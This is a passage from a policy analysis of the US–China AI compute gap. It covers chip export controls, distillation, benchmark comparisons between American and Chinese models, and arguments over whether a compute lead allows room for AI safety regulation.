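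*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much individual methods improve efficiency and found that most of the gains up to 2023 came from methods that help more as training runs get larger, above all the switch to the transformer. If so, a lab with less compute would gain less from the same method, and sharing methods would close less of the gap than the calculation above implies.

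### Whether Chinese labs use chips more efficiently

Chinese labs have had strong reasons to economise on compute. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026), testimony to a House committee, lists several of their techniques besides mixture-of-experts designs. DeepSeek and Moonshot have each developed forms of attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, that need less computation. Moonshot also stores Kimi K2 Thinking's numbers in 4 bits. An analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov 2026) credits Chinese labs with making attention calculations about ten times simpler. The total saving is smaller because attention is only part of a model's computation.

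The best test would compare models trained with equal compute, and Epoch AI's data from mid-2025 allow a rough one:

| Model | Released | Training calculations | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 138.5 |

Alibaba's model beat OpenAI's by almost 6 points, or about five months of progress, but the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap. DeepSeek's model scored slightly below OpenAI's and used somewhat less compute. This is weak evidence for a general Chinese advantage. American labs also differ greatly from one another. By the same estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5 and scored lower.

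Chinese models look better on price. Osmonbekov reports that in business tasks tracked by one measurement company, they did about 75% of engineering work "reasonably well" for a fifth of the cost. CAISI found a smaller price difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. Prices include profit margins, so they are only an indirect guide to compute.

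Moonshot's Kimi K3 caught up with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 infers from remarks by the head of the coding company Cursor that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. If that estimate is right, Moonshot caught up partly by building a bigger model. K3 also needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer.

### What distillation contributes

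A lab that trains on a stronger model's outputs, a practice known as distillation, gets some of the benefit of the research behind that model without paying for it. In September 2026, US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other companies of using distillation to extract "capabilities worth billions" since 2024, Osmonbekov reports. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

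Moonshot, at least, apparently thinks distillation is worth some effort. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the lab started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it.

It is harder to establish how much Chinese labs gain from distillation. scaling01 notes that Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and suggests distillation as one cause. But the comparison covers the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, and scores on the index depend on skills that labs can easily train for. Chan argues that there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model, and that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese labs' papers as genuine.

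Kimi K3's results in cybersecurity fit the idea that distillation matters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, of 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit, while the best American models did so in 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. A plausible reason is that the public versions of American models refuse many such requests, which leaves a distiller with little to copy. Moonshot may also just have spent less effort on these skills.

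### How benchmarks can understate the gap

Labs choose which results to publish. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported for K3, scaling01 counts 24 that test vision or agent tasks and none that test cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. How K3 compares with US models depends heavily on the field tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported tests in which K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. A week later, the British and American institutes found it far behind on cyber attacks.

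CAISI avoided selective results by choosing its tests in advance. It is part of the US government, which may prefer to find an American lead, but it published its method and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

Comparing release dates also understates the lead. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release. scaling01 thinks the true gap is about a month longer than release dates show, because safety testing is more thorough in the US. These corrections add a month or two, so they explain only a small part of the difference between eight months and 20.

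### New chips take time to produce new models

The tenfold lead is a projection for the end of 2026. Labs built their current models with chips they had earlier, because deploying chips takes time, and experiments and training then take months. The lead at the end of 2025 is a better guide to models released in mid-2026. That lead was between 2.7 and 5.4 to 1, depending on how much of China's compute its largest labs used.

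The table shows the lag in months that each lead would produce, assuming fourfold growth in compute and the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues found.

| Lead in compute | Methods never shared | Shared after six months | Shared at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| 5.4 to 1 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| 2.7 to 1 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Given the earlier leads and quick sharing, the expected lag is five to eight months, which roughly matches the better measures. These two factors therefore explain most of the puzzle without any special Chinese efficiency or distillation, although both probably helped. The result is fragile because it uses a rate of progress from before reasoning models existed and assumes each Chinese lab has an average share of compute, which probably overstates how much Moonshot and Z.ai have.

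If this explanation is right and the lead in compute really grew during 2026, rivals' models should fall further behind in 2027, as labs release models trained on the new chips.

### Where the shortage shows

Chinese developers describe compute as a constraint. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several of them, concluded that shortages were holding back Chinese AI. It cited an estimate that OpenAI had about as much compute as the whole Chinese industry. That is higher than estimates for the end of 2025, which put OpenAI's compute at about 60% of ChinaTalk's total for China.

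A lack of money is part of the problem. A shortage of computing power limited Z.ai's growth earlier in 2026 until new financing eased it, according to Li (2026), in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends*. The company then raised its target for yearly recurring revenue by 25%, to $3 billion. Evidently, it had customers it could not serve, and enough chips were available to buy or rent once it could pay. Chan similarly says that Chinese start-ups in general have both fewer chips and less capital than their American rivals.

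The new limits on renting abroad are harder to solve with money. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarises reports by Reuters and The Information, based on insiders:

- Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3.
- Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026. It now aims for the end of the year, and the restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
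- If Moonshot loses its foreign compute entirely, the time between its leading models could grow from six months to 12 or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, only slightly more than the lag CAISI measured in April.

DeepSeek is trying to replace foreign chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

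Running fewer experiments may be the most important effect of a compute shortage and the hardest to observe, because labs rarely report the ideas they had no chips to test. A lab can protect its flagship model for a while by cutting research on later ones, so its latest release may perform well even when the shortage is serious.

### Lennart Heim's argument that the economy matters more

Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that comparing the best models leaves out most of what compute is used for. In his analogy, a company with one factory can make a flagship product as good as that of a rival with ten, but it cannot make as many and has less room to try new product lines. Similarly, a country with less compute can concentrate enough of it to train one competitive model, but it will support fewer leading labs and serve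 fewer users.

Heim compares AI systems to employees. If each one needs a certain amount of compute, a country with ten times as much compute can run ten times as many, in drug discovery, logistics and AI research itself. He also expected export controls to matter more as training runs grew to need hundreds of thousands of chips.

He predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025. At the end of that year, the best Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. His error supports his wider case in one respect, since compute may matter more for the best models than he assumed.

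There are several objections to the argument about deployment:

- The relevant ratio is smaller than ten, because the American labs' lead in memory bandwidth, the better guide to inference, is only about 6 to 1.
- Virtual employees differ in how much compute they need. If a cheaper model can do most routine work, a country can employ more of them per chip.
- Chinese models don't have to run on Chinese chips. Chan notes that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face. Companies anywhere can run these models on their own hardware.
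- Having chips doesn't mean using them well. Chan describes adoption as a separate race, in which China is putting AI into factories, cars and robots.

The point about downloads counts most against Heim's claim that scarce compute limits China's influence abroad, and less against his claim about economic benefit. When an American company runs Qwen on American chips, the work is done in the American economy, and Alibaba may earn nothing from it. The low revenue of Chinese AI firms fits Heim's view, although low prices and free models also keep revenue down.

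His mention of AI research connects the two arguments, because a lead in deployment could become a lead in models. If AI systems do a growing share of the research on new models, the number of them a lab can run will affect how fast its models improve.

### What would show the gap in models widening

A lag that grows over several releases on the same index would be better evidence than one late model, especially if it appears on private tests and long tasks, where labs have less chance to prepare. Lost rentals should mainly affect models released after the February 2027 licence deadline, so the timing of the lag also matters.

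scaling01 made a forecast that can serve as a baseline. On the trend up to July 2026, Chinese models would reach an Epoch score of 161, the estimate for Mythos Preview, in March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. If none has done so by July, Chinese progress will have slowed. American models have moved on in the meantime. By October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 and two other American models were ahead of it, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

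Measuring the lag only on release day can hide a slowdown in releases, so the time between them matters too. Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind the frontier when it comes out. If the next one follows after six months, the lag grows from five months to 11 before that release, and averages eight. If it follows after 12 months, the lag grows to 17 and averages 11.

If the gap widens, compute won't be the only possible cause. American labs are blocking distillation while the government is restricting rentals, and either could slow Chinese labs down. Estimates of training compute would help separate the two effects. If Chinese training runs stop growing while American ones continue to grow, a shortage of chips is the likelier cause. If Chinese runs grow as fast as American ones but the models still fall behind, losing access to American models' outputs is the better explanation.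 Comparing Chinese companies would also help, because a chip shortage should hurt Moonshot, which relied on foreign chips for K3, more than a lab with plenty of its own.

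## What the estimates are used to argue about export controls and competition

In December 2026 the US Congress is close to writing limits on chip sales to China into law. Supporters and opponents of the limits often cite the same estimates of computing power but draw opposite conclusions.

### Chip policy in December 2026

US rules still allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, case by case. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that President Trump and Jensen Huang brokered an arrangement in which the chips travel from Taiwan through the US so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But Nvidia stopped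 shipping in November, when Beijing had already held back most imports. Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reports.

Three bills are likely to go into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

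- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, which would presumably include the H200.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips sent abroad.
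- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the sponsors needed, but the bills are not yet law. An earlier measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from last year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. China's government denounced the new bills in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

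Congress is also asking why the existing rules were poorly enforced. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. Huang says Nvidia did not know its chips were being diverted. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what Commerce told the company. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Scott's committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

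Nvidia has begun to tighten its own checks. On 30 November it said neoclouds outside the US would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

### What three million H200s would do

In December 2025, McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, made the best-known numerical case against selling H200s to China. He calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

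The calculation is easy to repeat in H100e, because an H200 counts as one. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make equal numbers of 910Cs and 950s in 2026 and only 950s in 2027:

| Year | Huawei, median case | Huawei, aggressive case | H200 exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.6 million | 1.3 million | 3.0 million |
| 2027 | 1.0 million | 2.0 million | 4.5 million |

If Huawei's output kept growing at the same rate, it would pass three million H100e in 2028 in the aggressive case and in 2030 in the median case. Epoch AI's newer estimate for 2026, about 880,000 H100e, falls between the two cases. The arithmetic in McGuire's comparison is therefore sound, though China's other chipmakers would add some output.

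McGuire's assumption that three million H200s would be exported is the weak part of his estimate. He chose that number because it was about 9% of the computing power he expected Nvidia to produce in 2026, well below the 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the controls. But at the 2024 price, three million H200s would cost $84 billion, 35 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October. The US licences cover at most a million chips, and the Chinese government has let in far fewer.

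The effect on the American lead depends on how many chips arrive. Earlier estimates imply that at the end of 2026 American companies can use about 36 million H100e and Chinese companies about 4.4 million, without any H200s. Adding H200s to the Chinese total gives:

| H200s that Chinese companies get | US lead |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1 to 1 |
| 100,000 (if all ten approved buyers have 10,000) | 7.9 to 1 |
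| 600,000 (the reported stock in Hong Kong) | 7.1 to 1 |
| 1 million (the most the licences allow) | 6.6 to 1 |
| 3 million (McGuire's case) | 4.8 to 1 |

If American companies would otherwise have bought the three million chips, the last ratio falls to 4.4. McGuire is right that sales on that scale would greatly reduce the lead, but the sales so far have barely changed it.

Another of his comparisons is already out of date. He wrote that if four Chinese companies each put an equal share of the chips, 750,000, in one data centre, each site would be about three times as large as the biggest then operating. Colossus 2, now the largest, has since reached 1.11 million H100e, so each site would be about two-thirds its size. Each would still have nine times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site.

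### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

Anthropic's essay *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI capabilities if it closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. It cites a study that puts the American advantage in compute at about 11 to 1 if the US strengthens its restrictions, so the ratio isn't an estimate of the lead at the time of publication.

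A 24-month gap, the upper end of Anthropic's range, would require much more than chip controls. On the earlier assumptions about growth in compute and methods, a 10-to-1 compute lead produces a 14-month gap if methods take six months to reach China. With that same delay, a 24-month gap would require a lead of about 75 to 1. If Chinese labs never learned the methods from American ones, 16 to 1 would be enough. Keeping methods secret would therefore matter at least as much as controlling chips, but secrecy is difficult because researchers publish papers and change jobs.

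Anthropic also argues that more compute leads to better methods, because it allows more experiments, and that this effect will grow as AI does more of the research. If so, the same lead in compute could produce a longer gap in future than it does now. Pilz and Khan share the aim of increasing the US lead, as the title of their report, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, makes clear.

### Whether selling chips would hold back Huawei

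Huang opposes the controls. He says that China already has enough computing power, since it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and that the controls hand a large market to Huawei. In April he called conceding that market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. In the strategic version of this argument, as Rhodium Group describes it, sales would keep China dependent on American technology, while controls speed up its efforts to do without it.

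Some organizations that don't sell chips make similar points. Asia Society reports the concern that overly broad restrictions could fragment research networks and weaken American companies without clear gains in security. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, says that foreign companies can take business from American ones when US rules are stricter than those of allies, and that models such as DeepSeek's show how well Chinese developers adapt to limited compute.

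Chinese companies are behaving as if they are short of compute. They have reportedly ordered $35 billion of weaker Nvidia cards, and sellers of smuggled H200 servers now ask three times last year's price. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The executive also dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

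The claim that Nvidia's sales to China would hold Huawei back is stronger in the long run than in the short run. Huawei already can't meet demand, and memory limits how many chips it can make, so losing some customers to Nvidia in 2026 would probably not have reduced its output. The sales could have had more effect on software, because DeepSeek might have put less work into running its models on Huawei chips if it could have bought Blackwells freely.

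China's response to the H200 is the best available test of whether chip sales create dependence. In 2025 McGuire thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the weaker H20 as a ploy to get better chips. Washington then approved the H200, and Beijing restricted that too. This counts against his explanation, unless Beijing was holding out for Blackwells. It counts even more against the idea that the US can keep China dependent by offering chips one generation behind. Opponents of controls can reply that Beijing learned from four years of restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. Anthropic points out that China began its large chip subsidies before the controls, but that doesn't show how fast China would have developed its own chips without them.

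### What Rhodium Group's scenarios show

Rhodium Group considers two scenarios. In one, the US lets Chinese companies keep renting compute through American hyperscalers. In the other, it strictly enforces its export controls and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium measures the US lead by comparing the compute installed in the US with all the compute that Chinese firms can use.

| US policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
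|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

For any given rate of growth in Chinese chipmaking, strict enforcement leaves the US further ahead. The table combines each policy with both growth rates, but Huang argues that strict controls cause the faster growth. If he is right, the comparison is between strict enforcement with fast growth and rentals with slow growth, and both give a ratio of 5 to 1 in 2030. Counting today's chips cannot settle the main disagreement, which is about how much American policy affects Chinese chip production.

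Even under Huang's assumption, strict enforcement gives a much larger lead in 2027. How much that matters depends on when AI systems can build their successors without human help, which Rhodium Group says may be soon and identifies as the central dispute. A large lead in 2027 could be worth accepting a smaller one in 2030 if such systems would give the first country to build them a decisive advantage, but the later years matter more if the systems' effects come gradually.

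Rhodium Group concludes that the US must stop chip smuggling and unregulated rentals before either policy can work. American companies couldn't charge China for access, or use it as leverage, if Chinese firms could get the same chips elsewhere.

### What a large lead proves about the controls

Supporters of export controls often treat the lead as proof that the controls work, and Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful", but the size of the lead doesn't show what caused it. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. That difference alone could produce a lead of about the size analysts estimate. He argues that the Chinese companies spend less because they can't buy the chips, and the order for weaker cards suggests that they have money to spend.

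A rough comparison with China's share of Nvidia's sales before the controls gives a better idea of their effect. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold chips equivalent to about 13 million H100s. If China had kept its earlier share of 20% to 25%, it would have received the equivalent of 2.6 to 3.3 million H100s. It legally bought only about 440,000, more than 80% less. Adding the central estimates for smuggled and rented chips raises the total to about 2 million, so the controls reduced what Chinese companies could use by only about 20% to 40%. The true effect could be larger, because Chinese companies might also have rented chips abroad without the controls.

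By this estimate, the sales restrictions mostly worked as intended on legal purchases, but China used other routes to replace much of what it lost. That supports Anthropic's complaint about loopholes more than its claim of success. The estimate leaves out the controls on chipmaking machines and memory, which may have limited Huawei more than the chip rules limited Nvidia's customers.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI rather than semiconductors. If so, a better test is how far Chinese models trail American ones. A lag of four to eight months looks much less impressive than a ratio of 8 or 10 to 1. Opponents can cite that lag as evidence that the controls failed, while supporters can cite it as a reason to tighten them.

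### Whether the lead leaves room to slow down

Some people who want AI companies to be more cautious also cite the 10-to-1 lead. They argue that if the US is that far ahead, it can adopt safety rules without losing to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of rules like California's SB 53, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report serious problems.

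The blog assumes that testing a model costs $25 million and guesses that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing adds at most 0.1%. People at AI labs suggested the added cost was about 1%, mostly because of delay, staff and added complexity. Later requirements, such as outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1%. Together, these costs would mean the US could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times.

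The guess about training costs looks far too high, since OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion and final training runs use a small share of it. If one run costs $5 billion, $25 million is 0.5% of that. But the conclusion is still well supported, because at fourfold yearly growth, losing 2% of compute sets a lab back by about five days. In the earlier comparison between countries, a 2% loss would reduce the American lead from 8.1 to 7.9, about as much as delivering 100,000 H200s to China. Astral Codex Ten uses a similar comparison to criticise people who oppose safety rules because of China but support chip sales, which could reduce the lead far more.

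The blog's comparison with exports is flawed, however, because it sets a 10-to-1 lead in total compute beside forecasts of new compute. The Institute for Progress forecast that the US would add 10 to 31 times as much compute as China in 2026, or only about twice as much with large exports. Exports affect the ratio of total compute much less.

The argument is much weaker for a long pause than for testing and audits. American models are only months ahead, so if American labs stopped improving them for six months while Chinese labs continued at their usual pace, most of that lead would disappear, however many chips the Americans owned. China might catch up more slowly than this, because American labs would keep their chips and could resume with larger training runs, while Chinese labs would have no new American models to distil or imitate.

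Critics also worry about who would lead AI development if the US slowed down. Anthropic cites a count in which only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. It also cites a government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results are about the safeguards on released models and don't show how either country would handle a much more powerful system.

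Rhodium Group argues that people who want to slow frontier development have reason to support the strictest export controls. If they accept that falling behind China would be dangerous, the US can slow down only if China does too. The two countries could also agree to slow down together. Astral Codex Ten says that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, and that American caution might strengthen those in China who favour caution. Anthropic supports talks but thinks they work best when the US has a large lead.

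The blog concedes that some rules could hurt more than its figures suggest. For example, requiring every school or hospital that uses AI to carry out yearly assessments could slow adoption, the area where China is strongest, and having more chips wouldn't make up for that.

### Claims about military use

Senator Elizabeth Warren told Huang at the December hearing that no American she had met wanted "the Chinese military [to] use America's own AI technology against us" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Anthropic claims more specifically that China's armed forces are buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyber attacks.

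The military can buy a model without using it effectively in the field, and neither the purchase nor effective use shows how much computing power the military uses. None of the published chip counts separates military from civilian use, and ChinaTalk's rough estimate of workloads combines military uses with surveillance and industry.

Controls on the total number of chips would do little to prevent the uses Anthropic describes, because a few servers can run a DeepSeek model and a large country's army will always be able to find them. Anthropic's argument about future models is stronger. It says that if a Chinese lab had built something like Mythos Preview first, China's government would have had first access to a system that can find and combine software flaws by itself. That is a reason to care about which country leads, regardless of what the Chinese military has bought so far, but the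 argument depends on compute producing the lead.

### Who benefits from which estimate

Nvidia has the most direct financial interest. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks said the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill. Nvidia's sales look harmless if estimates of Chinese capacity are high, and urgent if estimates of Huawei's progress are high.

Anthropic competes with Chinese labs for customers and needs scarce chips that Nvidia might otherwise sell to China. Tighter controls would help it on both counts, whether or not they improve safety. Researchers who advocate controls have reputations tied to the policy, and Chinese officials have an interest in calling it useless. These interests don't make an estimate wrong, but they are a good reason to check which conclusion its assumptions favor. McGuire's aggressive case doubled his own figures for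 Huawei, which worked against his conclusion, but the conclusion still held.

Anthropic reports that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and the Hudson Institute warns that the gap between the companies' best chips could reach 17 times by 2027. All three figures match McGuire's analysis, so they probably share one source, and repeating them can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

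### Competition among American labs

The leading American labs are much closer to one another in compute than to their Chinese rivals. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, OpenAI's lead is about three and a half months over Anthropic and nine months over SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI.

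This weakens the argument that a large lead over China gives American labs time to be careful. A lab that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to an American rival within weeks, however far behind China is. Rules that apply to all American labs avoid that problem, and this may be a better argument for regulation than the ratio of American to Chinese computing power.

Export controls also affect competition within the US, because they change who can get chips. McGuire wrote that Nvidia could barely meet American demand. Labs that rent Nvidia chips have the most to gain when fewer go to China. Google has less to gain because it relies mainly on its own TPUs. The November rule could have a similar effect. Chinese companies rent an estimated 1 to 1.7 million H100e abroad, about as much as Anthropic or OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If they have to give up those chips, American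 labs could rent some of them, though clusters in Malaysia may suit inference better than a lab's most secret research.

### Developers outside the US and China

If the world has about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, and American and Chinese companies use about 40 million, everyone else has roughly 12 million. That is more than twice China's total, but it is spread over dozens of countries and thousands of companies. Europe plans to spend €30 billion on large AI data centres, but most of that money had still not been secured in August, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*. The plan would cost about as much as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene.

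Access to American chips can quickly change a smaller country's position. The 35,000 GB300s that the US planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 equal about 89,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. But this access depends on US policy. The January 2025 AI Diffusion rule would have capped chip exports to most smaller countries, and Harithas (2025) suggested that some might respond by forming a bloc. The November rule formally withdrew most of the Diffusion rule, Morrison Foerster notes, but its new licence requirements mean that a Brazilian or Malaysian developer may find it easier to rent from an American cloud provider than to buy its own chips.

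McGuire warns that large H200 sales would let Chinese cloud companies build data centres around the world. That would hurt American providers, but a developer in Jakarta or São Paulo would gain another supplier. Such developers can also download Chinese models and run them on their own machines, though Anthropic says Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models private.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the US can't match the scale of China's market and factories without combining its allies' demand and production with its own. The MATCH Act would test how far those allies will go along with US export controls. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of protecting a lead that belongs mostly to American companies.
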